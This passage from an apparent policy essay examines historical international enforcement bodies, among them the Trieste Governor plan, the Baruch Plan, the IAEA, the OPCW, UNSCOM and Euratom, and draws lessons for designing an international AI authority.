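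### Who commanded the police and the soldiers?

A Director of Public Security would recruit the police and could dismiss them. The Governor would appoint the Director, from the government's list or, after consultation, from outside it, and could remove him. The Director could not be an Italian or Yugoslav citizen. The elected government would give him his day-to-day instructions, while the Governor would receive regular reports and could comment on those instructions. A Governor who lost confidence in the police could therefore replace their chief, which no High Commissioner in Danzig could do.

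Article 3 made the Territory neutral and demilitarised. It allowed no armed forces except at the Security Council's direction, no paramilitary groups and no military arrangements with any state. The Statute does not give reasons, but the drafters were probably concerned that both neighbours claimed the city, and that a garrison from either would have raised the same fears as Polish troops in Danzig. The ban on paramilitary groups would also have covered groups like the stormtroopers who undermined the League in Danzig. As a result, the Governor would have no soldiers of his own once the transition ended, and any permanent member could stop the Council from sending some.

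For the transition, Annex VII gave the Governor up to 15,000 soldiers, 5,000 each from Britain, the United States and Yugoslavia. They would serve him for 90 days after he took office and then leave within another 45, unless he told the Security Council that he still needed them. He could call on any of the three commanders for support, and they had to give it promptly. However, each commander's government could refuse to take part in an operation if it informed the Council.

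Unlike the High Commissioner, who depended on Poland, the Governor could have turned to a second country if the first refused him. But none of the three countries he could have asked was neutral, because Yugoslavia wanted the city for itself and Britain and the United States wanted to stop Yugoslavia from getting it.

### The Governor's special powers

Article 22 allowed the Governor to act alone when he saw a threat to the Territory's independence or integrity, to public order or to respect for human rights. The case had to permit no delay "in his opinion", so nobody else had to confirm the emergency first. He could directly order "appropriate measures", require officials to carry them out and, if he thought it necessary, take control of the security services. He had to report to the Security Council immediately, and the Assembly could petition the Council about anything he had done.

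With a power like this, Seán Lester could have taken over Danzig's police on the night of the attack in June 1936, ordered them to disarm the stormtroopers and informed Geneva the next morning. He would not have needed Polish help or a vote of the League Council. The power fixed the worst gap in the Danzig settlement, at least on paper, but it did not ensure that the police would obey, which had been the problem in the Saar.

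The article was also remarkably loose. It did not define an appropriate measure, and the Governor's orders had no expiry date. The Security Council could presumably have overruled him, but only by a decision, and one permanent member could have vetoed that. His dismissal would have required a decision too. A Governor with one loyal friend among the permanent members might have ruled by emergency order until his five years were up. (How an AI authority could limit such powers is a question for a later section.)

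### Could the Security Council govern a city?

The states that wrote the treaty could not assign work to the Security Council without its acceptance, and some members doubted that the Council could accept. Norman Makin, the Australian delegate, pointed out that the Council would in effect become Trieste's supreme governing body, according to the Rotorua Morning Post's *Trieste Control by Security Council* (1947). The Syrian delegate found nothing in the UN Charter to justify that.

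Four chapters of the UN Charter give the Security Council specific powers. They cover the peaceful settlement of disputes, sanctions and force, regional organisations, and trusteeship, under which the UN supervised the administration of certain territories. None of them mentions appointing a Governor for a port such as Trieste. On 10 January 1947, Assistant Secretary-General Arkady Sobolev read out a legal opinion on the subject, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Ninety-first Meeting* (1947). The opinion relied on Article 24, in which UN members give the Council "primary responsibility" for peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. The Secretary-General considered those words broad enough to cover Trieste.

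He also had evidence from the 1945 San Francisco conference that drew up the Charter. A committee there rejected an amendment that would have required members to obey only those Council decisions that rested on the particular chapters, and speakers on both sides recognised that the Council had wider powers. On this reading, only the purposes and principles of the UN limited the Council, and every member had to carry out its decisions on Trieste.

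The Council approved the Statute the same day in Resolution 16, by ten votes to none. The UN Security Council's *Approval of the Statute of the Free Territory of Trieste* (1947) records that Australia abstained. Syria voted in favour despite its objection. The legal argument succeeded, though it is so broad that it seems to leave little reason for the Charter to list particular powers. The International Court of Justice quoted the Secretary-General's statement with approval in its 1971 opinion on Namibia.

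The precedent is useful for an AI authority because it suggests that the Council could accept a role under an AI treaty, such as appointing an official or hearing an appeal, without first declaring a threat to the peace. But the Council's permanent members could still use their veto, and Resolution 16 set no deadline for choosing a Governor.

### The search for a Governor

In December 1946 Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States promised to "do their utmost" to find a Governor by the time the peace treaty came into force. The UN Security Council's *Four Hundred and Eleventh Meeting* (1949) records the Soviet and British delegates' rival accounts of what went wrong.

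In the British account, the Soviet Union caused the delay in choosing a governor. In January 1947 Sir Alexander Cadogan, the British delegate, raised the matter with his Soviet colleague, Andrei Gromyko, who had no instructions. In February Gromyko received a list of five candidates and could not comment on any of them. In April he proposed two of his own within a few days, and the others rejected both. By then the United States would accept any of six candidates and Britain any of five. A month later Gromyko could still accept only his own two.

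On 13 June, Britain wrote to the president of the Security Council asking to put the appointment on its agenda (UN Security Council, 1947). In July the Council set up a subcommittee to collect information about the candidates, and on 2 September Britain added a Colonel Flückiger to the list. Yakov Malik, a later Soviet delegate, said the subcommittee had no objection to him. But the post was still empty when the treaty came into force on 15 September.

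Malik complained mostly about the following year. In January 1948 the British delegate said he had no instructions to discuss the candidates, and the American delegate could not say when his instructions would arrive. On 9 March the Soviet delegate read out eight names already before the Council. Britain called them unacceptable, and the United States agreed but, according to Malik, gave no reason. In February 1949 Malik offered to support Flückiger, Britain's earlier candidate, but the Council never appointed him.

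Each delegate was making a case for his own government, but both accounts can still be broadly true because they mostly cover different periods. The Soviet Union seems to have done most of the stalling in the first half of 1947, and by early 1948 the Western powers were doing most of it.

### Why Washington preferred an empty post

A secret State Department telegram is better evidence of the American position than speeches are. Around the beginning of January 1948, the department told Warren Austin, the U.S. representative at the UN, that it would accept only "an absolutely top-notch governor" and was content with the status quo until it found one. It added that it would be dangerous to change the situation in Trieste, where 10,000 American and British troops were a stabilising influence. If the Soviet Union unexpectedly accepted an American candidate, Austin was to answer that so much time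 had passed that he would have to ask whether the man was still available.

On 6 February the U.S. State Department acknowledged that it had given Austin the "distasteful task" of "stalling any effort by SC to agree on a governor". It proposed that he draw attention to conditions in the Yugoslav zone instead of finding fault with the candidates. The Security Council could ask Yugoslavia for a report and wait for it before returning to the appointment.

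The officials who wrote this were at least partly sincere. They expected a Governor to face Yugoslav infiltration he could not resist, and they suspected that Moscow might accept any candidate because it could obstruct him once he took office. They also saw the Anglo-American force as a barrier against a Communist attack on Italy.

Annex VII made it very easy for the Western powers to keep their 10,000 soldiers in Trieste. Under its first article, the Allied military commands would administer their zones until a Governor took office, and the treaty set no limit on how long this could last. Once in office, the Governor would decide whether foreign troops were still necessary, so agreeing on a Governor meant letting him decide whether those soldiers stayed. His strong powers made the choice of person more important to both sides, and probably made agreement less likely.

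On 20 March 1948 Britain, France and the United States proposed returning the whole Territory to Italy. NZPA's *Return of Trieste to Italy* reports that they blamed the Security Council's failure to agree on a Governor and accused Yugoslavia of virtually absorbing its own zone, evicting Italians and suppressing opposition newspapers there. The UK Cabinet's *Cabinet conclusions regarding the future of the Free Territory of Trieste* (1948) show that British ministers heard a similar justification two days later. The complaint about the Governor was hardly honest from the United States, which had been working to prevent an agreement, but the charges against Yugoslavia may well have been fair.

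Malik thought the proposal's real purpose was to influence the Italian election that April. The timing supports him, and Washington certainly had the election in mind, but its telegrams show that it already wanted to keep troops in Trieste. The Soviet Union did not accept the proposal. In a 1950 note published by the U.S. State Department, Britain still told Moscow that British troops occupied Zone A in accordance with the peace treaty.

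### Government by generals

The generals had the powers of an occupying army without the duties that the Statute imposed on a Governor. British and American officials apparently found the Statute more useful for justifying efforts to keep order than for limiting how the generals did so. In October 1947 the British commander of Zone A, Terence Airey, advised against promising the Security Council that he would apply the Permanent Statute, as the American political adviser in Trieste, Joyce (1947), reported to Washington. Two months later, after Communists demonstrated in the city, the acting US secretary of state, Lovett, wanted Austin to remind the Council of its duty under the Statute to maintain public order, and to affirm that the British and American commanders would fulfil it.

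On 8 October 1953 Britain and the United States announced that they would hand the administration of Zone A to Italy. Yugoslavia's leader, Josip Broz Tito, threatened to treat the arrival of Italian troops as an act of aggression, and Italy and Yugoslavia moved soldiers towards the border. In early November pro-Italian crowds fought the police in Trieste, who shot six people dead on 5 and 6 November. The police were mostly local recruits under British officers and answered to the British zone commander, General John Winterton.

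Article 22 covered this kind of disorder. Winterton could command the police as a Governor could have, but he did not have to report to the Security Council at once, and the Free Territory had no elected Assembly to petition the Council. A Governor would have had to explain the shootings to someone outside his own government, though he might have handled the riots no better, since the crowd wanted Italian rule and would have seen him as one more foreigner.

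American and British negotiators reached the settlement in private talks in London, first with Yugoslavia, from February to May 1954, and then with Italy. Under the agreement of 5 October, Italy took over Zone A and Yugoslavia kept Zone B, with a small boundary adjustment in Yugoslavia's favour. The Soviet Union merely took note of the agreement, after years of demanding that a Governor be appointed.

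### Would a better appointment rule have saved the plan?

The narrow lesson of Trieste is that an emergency power cannot be used until somebody holds the office that carries it. The drafters had provided for deadlock elsewhere in the Statute. If the Assembly did not pass a budget, the previous one continued. If two parties to a dispute over the Statute's meaning could not agree on the third member of an arbitration commission, either could ask the UN Secretary-General to choose. The Security Council could name a provisional Governor, but only to replace one who had died, fallen ill or lost his post. Nobody could fill the office if the Council never agreed on the first Governor.

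Under a 1946 draft, published as the U.S. State Department's *Provisional Government of the Free City of Trieste*, military government would have ended within a month of the treaty's entry into force, and a commission of the four powers would have taken over without having to agree on a single governor. The commission might easily have deadlocked later. On 20 March 1948, the same day as the Western declaration on Trieste, the Soviet delegation walked out of the four-power council that governed Germany. But the four-power commission in Austria lasted until 1955, so failure was not certain.

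A default appointment might also have changed who benefited from the veto. If the Secretary-General had been free to choose Flückiger on 15 September 1947, the United States would have needed a Security Council decision to remove him, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed it. Washington could stall so easily in 1948 because it only had to find another fault with the candidates, and never had to cast a veto or renounce the treaty.

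The opposing view is that the great powers no longer wanted a Free Territory, so no procedure could have produced one. The evidence for this is very strong for the United States in 1948, because its officials secretly recorded what they were doing and why. Soviet intentions are harder to judge. In March 1948 the U.S. State Department learned from Paris that the French foreign ministry had heard Moscow would not oppose Italy's recovery of Zone A if the British and Americans left. The report was second-hand, but it suggests that Moscow cared more about removing Western troops than about the Free Territory. Moscow also gave up little by supporting Flückiger in 1949, because Stalin had broken with Tito by then and a Governor would have weakened Yugoslavia's hold on Zone B as well as the Western hold on Zone A.

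A Governor who took office in September 1947 would still have needed cooperation from the armies already there. Yugoslavia could have refused to give up Zone B, and Britain and the United States had a treaty right to keep their soldiers out of any operation to force it out. He would probably have governed Zone A at most, with the help of its police. So the political explanation accounts for most of the failure. A better appointment rule would have forced the great powers to abandon the plan openly, and perhaps later, but it probably could not have made them support him.

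An AI authority would be vulnerable to the same tactic. If its director held emergency powers and the United States and China could each block the appointment, either could disable those powers without leaving the treaty. The United States did something similar at the World Trade Organization by blocking appointments to the Appellate Body until, in December 2019, too few members remained to hear cases. The treaty's drafters could make this harder by naming the first director in the text, keeping each director in office until a successor takes over, and letting a deputy act if the post falls vacant. A state that wanted to stop the authority would then have to defy a sitting director.

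## What have nuclear and chemical inspectors been able to enforce?

On 14 June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security. No veto would protect a state that broke its rules. This authority would have had far more power than the Governor of Trieste would have had.

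The Soviet Union refused, and the permanent inspectorates that states did create are much weaker. The IAEA, founded in 1957, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), founded in 1997, can report a breach but cannot force a government to end it. UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s could enter any site and destroy the weapons they found, but only because Iraq had just lost a war.

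### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

In a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run any plant that made bomb material in dangerous quantities, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Governments and companies could do less dangerous work, such as running research reactors, with a licence from the Authority.

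Ownership was partly a way to make inspection easier. If only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, inspectors could treat any such plant run by someone else as a breach, whatever its stated purpose. Inspectors in a data centre have no such simple test. For this reason, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager revive the idea in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), arguing that an international monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than other schemes, though it might erode national sovereignty.

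Baruch wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences: possessing or using a bomb, possessing or separating bomb material, seizing one of the Authority's plants, wilfully interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. He added the penalties himself. The State Department study he built on, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, did not address enforcement or the veto, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. It relied more on spreading the Authority's plants among many countries, so that no state would gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its soil.

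Baruch opposed the veto mostly because he thought a violator could build a bomb too quickly to allow a long debate in the Security Council. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Arms controllers now call this the breakout time, the time a violator needs to get from an open or detected breach to the forbidden result.

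Baruch was much vaguer about who would punish violators. The Authority would have plants, laboratories and inspectors, but no soldiers. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, read the plan as including the possibility of an atomic attack on a violator, which only the United States could have carried out in 1946. They also think the veto was probably worthless strategically, because the only real sanction after a breakdown would have been the threat of war, which a Security Council veto could not prevent. This is convincing for a breach by the Soviet Union or the United States, but the veto would have mattered more for a breach by a smaller state, where trade sanctions might have been enough.

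### Why the Soviet Union refused

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States was never likely to accept, because it was the only country with bombs to destroy.

The Soviet Union had a serious reason to object to the order of the steps in the American plan. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was working. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because Washington could have left partway through, after learning a great deal and giving up little.

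Another reason was that Stalin wanted a bomb, and he had launched a crash programme to build one in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes the cables he exchanged that autumn with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. In November Molotov won Stalin's approval to propose permanent international inspection, run by special bodies within the Security Council system. Moscow was therefore willing, at least on paper, to discuss inspections, as long as it kept its veto over what followed inspections.

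The Soviet offer may have been purely tactical. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would not have given up his bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. The Americans were hardly more sincere by then. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the administration had lost hope in international control by mid-1946 and negotiated only for propaganda. At the end of December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council ensured that the plan went no further.

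### What the IAEA kept

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, looks more like Molotov's offer than Baruch's plan. It inspects nuclear plants and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy, but it does not run the plants, and the Security Council decides on punishment. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons must let the agency check all their nuclear material. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China kept their weapons and accept only the inspections they volunteer for. An AI authority on this model would have the least power over the countries it was mainly meant to restrain.

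An IAEA case goes through these steps:

1. Inspectors compare a state's declarations with what they measure. If the two do not match, the agency asks for an explanation and can request a special inspection of a site the state has not declared.
2. The Director General reports unresolved problems to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states and generally meets five times a year, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024).
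3. The Board votes on whether the state is in non-compliance. A simple majority is enough, and nobody has a veto.
4. The Board calls on the state to put things right and reports the case to all members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. The agency's Statute requires this report but sets no deadline for it.
5. The Security Council may impose sanctions or authorise force, subject to the veto.

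The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly provides information, but it can impose some penalties. Its Board can withdraw the agency's technical help and demand the return of material it supplied. If the Board recommends it, the General Conference of all members can suspend a state's rights by a two-thirds majority. These penalties matter little to a government that is prepared to risk sanctions for a bomb. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) slightly understates the agency's powers when it concludes that the agency cannot act directly and only provides information.

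### North Korea: thirteen years from referral to sanctions

North Korea first let IAEA inspectors check its whole nuclear programme in 1992. An older agreement had covered only a Soviet-supplied research reactor. The government said it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but the inspectors' samples indicated it had done so several times. In February 1993, partly because of American satellite pictures, the agency requested a special inspection of two sites at Yongbyon that seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

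On 1 April, seven weeks after the request, the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported the case to the Security Council. In May the Council passed Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. China, which opposed sanctions, abstained. In June 1994 the IAEA suspended technical assistance, the main penalty it could impose itself. North Korea left the agency three days later.

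A deal between North Korea and the United States did more than the Council had. In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of a secret uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and left the treaty in January 2003. The Board referred the case again in February, and the Council again imposed no measures.

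On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. The Council imposed wide sanctions five days later, more than thirteen years after the first referral. It could act fast, but did so only when China and Russia no longer wanted to block it, and by then North Korea had a nuclear weapon. If an AI authority relied on referral, the Council might be unwilling to act until a dangerous model had caused visible harm.

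North Korea let inspectors back in 2007 and expelled them for the last time in 2009. When the agency described the country's new enrichment plant in 2011, it relied on what North Korea had shown a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) pointed out that the agency had gathered no new first-hand information there for about three years.

### Iran, from exposure to sanctions

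In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building secret nuclear sites. Inspectors soon confirmed that Iran had hidden material and activities, but the Board put off a formal finding while Britain, France and Germany negotiated a pause in uranium enrichment. The pause broke down in August 2005, and the Board found non-compliance the next month. It asked for a report to the Security Council in February 2006, according to NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group. In July the Council demanded that Iran stop enrichment, and in December it imposed the first sanctions.

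The UN Security Council's sanctions did not make Iran obey the order to suspend uranium enrichment. Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 to about 19,000 in 2013. The sanctions probably helped bring Iran to negotiate, though separate American and European measures against its oil exports and banks seem to have hurt it more. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme and accept closer inspection in return for sanctions relief.

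| Case | Suspicion | Board's finding | Referral | UN sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 1992 | April 1993 | April 1993 | October 2006, after a nuclear test |
| Iran, secret sites | August 2002 | September 2005 | February 2006 | December 2006 |
| Iran, unexplained uranium traces | 2019 | June 2025 | September 2026 | No new ones; the old ones returned in September 2025 |

### How the snapback turned the veto around

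The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal knew that if the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions and Iran then cheated, Russia or China could veto new ones. They agreed on a procedure called snapback to prevent this. Any party to the deal could complain to the Council of serious non-performance, and the old sanctions would return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the sanctions relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning if another permanent member wanted them back.

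Under the Council's resolution, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), the old sanctions would end once the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the required steps. A finding by inspectors could therefore lift sanctions without another vote, but reimposing them required a complaint from a government.

The United States left the deal in 2018 and tried to trigger the snapback in August 2020. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected that it was no longer a party, and the sanctions did not return. Britain, France and Germany were still parties when they triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before the power expired. On 19 September, a resolution to continue the sanctions relief won only four votes. The sanctions came back at the end of 27 September, New York time.

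The snapback worked as designed as a legal device and took one month, far less than either referral in the 2000s. Its practical effect was smaller because Russia and China called it void and did not accept that the old resolutions applied. It also made inspection harder, at least for a time. Iran had signed terms in Cairo on 9 September for the inspectors' return, but after the snapback it said they no longer applied, and it formally ended them in November.

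An AI treaty could copy the method only if there were already sanctions to suspend. American limits on chip sales to China are the closest equivalent, but the US government alone controls them and can already restore them without anyone else's approval. China has no obvious reason to endorse them in a treaty.

### The 2025 finding and the bombed sites

The IAEA's second case against Iran began with traces of uranium at sites that Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the Board ruled that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance. The resolution concluded that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material, according to a BBC report carried by Saudi Gazette. The Board could therefore find a breach without proving that Iran was building a bomb. An AI authority would need a similar rule, because a company could otherwise escape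 a finding by withholding its logs.

Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Later that month, Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The Board waited almost fifteen months before referring the case to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. UN sanctions had already been back for almost a year, so the referral had little left to achieve. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group calls it "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China can block further action.

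The loss of access is the more serious problem. Before the strikes, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade, which is roughly 90%. By the agency's yardstick, that is enough for ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. Inspectors use cameras, seals and regular measurements to keep an unbroken record of such material. The record for Iran's enriched uranium stopped in June 2025. Nobody outside the country can say how much has survived, though the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site.

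Inspectors in Iran visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the quarter before the IAEA Board's meeting of November 2026 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). By its report of 13 November, the agency was asking Iran only to consider "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that no inspector would see the damaged sites until the war that began in February 2026 had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met (Asharq Al-Awsat). Iran has also withdrawn its approval of particular inspectors. The Board's September resolution asked it to reverse this, according to Rudaw.

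In Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran's foreign ministry blames the attacks for the country's non-compliance. That cannot explain the non-compliance over uranium traces, which the Board ruled on before the attacks. It is a more plausible explanation for the missing inspections, since the agency acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. Whoever is right, the agency has no means of its own to gain entry if Iran refuses.

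### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 gives inspectors more access than the nuclear rules do. Any of its 193 members can demand an inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW Executive Council's 41 members, or 31 states, vote against it within 12 hours. Such a request would usually need a majority in favour, but under this rule a few allies of the accused state cannot block an inspection.

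The deadlines are also tight by diplomatic standards. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and it must let the inspectors inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival. Until then, the inspectors can watch the exits and check vehicles that leave. The state may cover equipment or restrict access to some rooms to protect unrelated secrets, if it offers the inspectors another way to answer their questions.

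On the same timetable, an AI authority would reach a data centre in about five days. That is early enough to catch a month-long training run, but someone could have moved a copy of the half-trained model elsewhere by then.

In almost thirty years, no member appears to have requested a challenge inspection, most likely because the accuser takes most of the risk. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect looks innocent, the accuser may have revealed what its spies knew, and the Executive Council can make it pay for an abusive request. The accuser can also expect a request against one of its own sites in return. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, add that states do not invoke such inspections when a great power backs the violator. They propose that unusual readings from chips or power meters should trigger an AI inspection automatically,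 so that no government has to accuse another. This would deal with the reluctance to request inspections, but the inspectors would still need the host's police to let them in.

### What the OPCW did about Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and within weeks Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under a plan agreed by the United States and Russia. The OPCW's Executive Council gave its inspectors the right to visit any site that another member linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted. This right was similar to a challenge inspection. The Security Council endorsed the plan in Resolution 2118.

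Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014, during a civil war. Few disarmament efforts have removed so much so quickly. The United States and Russia both backed this one, and Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had good reason to believe that the United States would launch missile strikes if he refused.

But Syria had not declared everything, and attacks with chlorine and sarin continued. The OPCW's fact-finding teams could say whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW team to identify the attackers. After it blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in late 2017. Inspectors did not reach the site of an April 2018 attack in Douma until two weeks after it happened.

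The OPCW's members then got around the veto. In June 2018 they voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation name culprits itself. Russia voted against, but no country has a veto in the conference of members, and two-thirds of the votes were enough. A new OPCW team reported in 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in 2017. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote and to sit on the Executive Council.

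This was about the strongest penalty the OPCW could impose alone, and it did not make Assad give up his remaining weapons. The findings have some value as evidence for later trials. Inspectors got much better access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government invited them in.

### Iraq: inspectors with the power to destroy

On 3 April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Security Council set the terms of the ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear programme and all missiles with a range above 150 km. The Council created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to deal with the chemical and biological weapons and the missiles, and assigned the nuclear programme to the IAEA. An embargo on Iraq's oil would stay in place until both bodies had finished their work.

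The inspectors could go anywhere without delay, copy any document, take samples, interview officials and order the destruction of what they found. They had their own helicopters and the use of an American U-2 spy plane. Before the war, IAEA inspectors had regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre but missed a secret weapons programme, partly because they looked only at what Iraq declared. With the new powers, the agency uncovered most of the programme within months. The programme's elements were then "removed, destroyed, or rendered harmless", according to a text excerpted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*.

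UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions, about 690 tonnes of chemical agent and some 3,000 tonnes of the ingredients. In 1996 it demolished Al Hakam, a plant where Iraq had made anthrax and botulinum toxin. When inspectors first visited Al Hakam in 1991, Iraq told them it was for animal feed. They disproved this by tracing Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, and finding that it had bought far more than its hospitals could use. An AI inspector could use records of chip deliveries in the same way. But UNSCOM took four years to make Iraq admit what the plant was for, even though it had access to every building.

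### How Iraq refused

Iraq tested the commission's powers from the start. In June 1991 soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing lorries carrying uranium-enrichment equipment. In September officials held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because they refused to return documents on the nuclear programme. The Security Council backed the inspectors, and they left with the documents.

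In July 1992 Iraq kept a team of inspectors out of the agriculture ministry. They waited outside for more than two weeks, then left because of harassment. A later team got in under a compromise over its members' nationalities and found nothing, but by then anyone wanting to remove files had had about three weeks to do so. The inspectors' written right to enter any building was of little use until someone outside credibly threatened Iraq.

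Those threats came from fewer and fewer countries. By 1997 Russia, France and China wanted to ease the embargo, and Iraq expelled the American inspectors that November. In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, negotiated special rules for eight presidential sites, where diplomats would accompany the inspectors. Iraq ended all cooperation in October. The inspectors left in December, hours before American and British air strikes, and did not return for four years.

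American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had destroyed nearly all its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991. Iraq had done so in secret and kept few records, so it could not prove the destruction later. Disarmament had therefore succeeded much better than the inspectors or their governments could know. A developer ordered to delete a model would have the same difficulty proving that it had complied.

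### Whose inspectors were they?

UNSCOM had no spies or satellites, so it depended on governments to tell it where to look. Governments also lent it most of its experts and paid their salaries. By the mid-1990s Iraq was hiding documents and equipment with the help of the security services that protected Saddam Hussein. To find the hidden material, UNSCOM began intercepting those services' radio traffic with American, British and Israeli help.

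Iraq had long called the inspectors spies. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that Washington had used the intercepts to learn about Saddam's security, and that American agencies had hidden listening equipment in the commission's video monitoring system without telling the commission. Richard Butler, its chairman, denied that he had let any government use the commission for spying. American officials replied that the intelligence work had served disarmament. The newspaper reports and the officials' reply could both be partly true, because the men who guarded Saddam also guarded the secrets the inspectors wanted. But the air strikes of December 1998 had hit some of those security services, which made Iraq's complaint harder to dismiss as an excuse.

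The affair contributed to the end of the commission, which the Security Council replaced in December 1999 with a body whose inspectors were on the UN's payroll. Iraq kept that body out until November 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade. An AI authority would depend on national intelligence in the same way to find hidden data centres, and its inspectors would see designs that rival governments would want.

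### What each body could do alone

| Body | Steps it could take alone | Steps that needed others |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch's Authority (proposed) | Run dangerous plants, license and inspect the rest | Governments would carry out the punishments |
| IAEA | Find a breach by majority vote, publish it, withdraw its own aid | The host state opens the site; the Security Council imposes sanctions |
| OPCW | Run routine inspections, name users of chemical weapons, suspend a member's rights | A member requests a challenge inspection; the host opens the site; states or the Council impose sanctions |
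| UNSCOM in Iraq | Choose any site, seize documents, order and supervise destruction | Governments supplied intelligence; the Council kept the embargo; American and British forces made the threats |

The IAEA and the OPCW owe most of their independent powers to majority voting. Both could condemn a state that Russia or China wanted to protect, and the OPCW could give itself a new power despite Russia's opposition. An AI authority could have the same voting rules without Security Council reform, if its members accepted them in the treaty. The United States and China might still refuse to join on those terms, as Stalin refused the terms of the Baruch Plan.

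The OPCW routinely inspects privately owned chemical plants, but it notifies the government, which has to make the company let the inspectors in.

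## Can an international body act directly against a company?

Companies build most frontier AI, but most international bodies can act against a company only through its government, as the OPCW does with chemical plants. A few can act directly. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can put outsiders in charge of part of a nuclear company and can fine an AI developer. The International Seabed Authority, a treaty body with about 170 members, can order a mining company to suspend work on the seabed.

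### Euratom's four sanctions

Six West European countries founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, in 1957 to develop nuclear power together. It now covers the whole EU, and the Commission runs its inspections. A company that handles uranium or plutonium has to declare its plant to the Commission and keep records of the material it uses. If it breaks these rules, Article 83 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) lets the Commission impose one of four sanctions, in order of severity:

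1. a warning;
2. the loss of special benefits, such as financial or technical help;
3. administration by an outside person or board for up to four months;
4. the withdrawal of some or all of the company's nuclear material.

The Commission chooses the sanction, but the company's home state must agree on the administrators. That state could presumably block the sanction by rejecting every name, much as the great powers blocked the appointment of a Governor for Trieste.

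Taking away a plant's uranium would close it. The Commission has an unusually strong legal position for doing this because Euratom formally owns the enriched uranium and plutonium under its safeguards, and companies only have the right to use them. An AI authority could gain similar power over developers if it owned the most advanced chips and leased them out, but chip makers and their governments would first have to agree.

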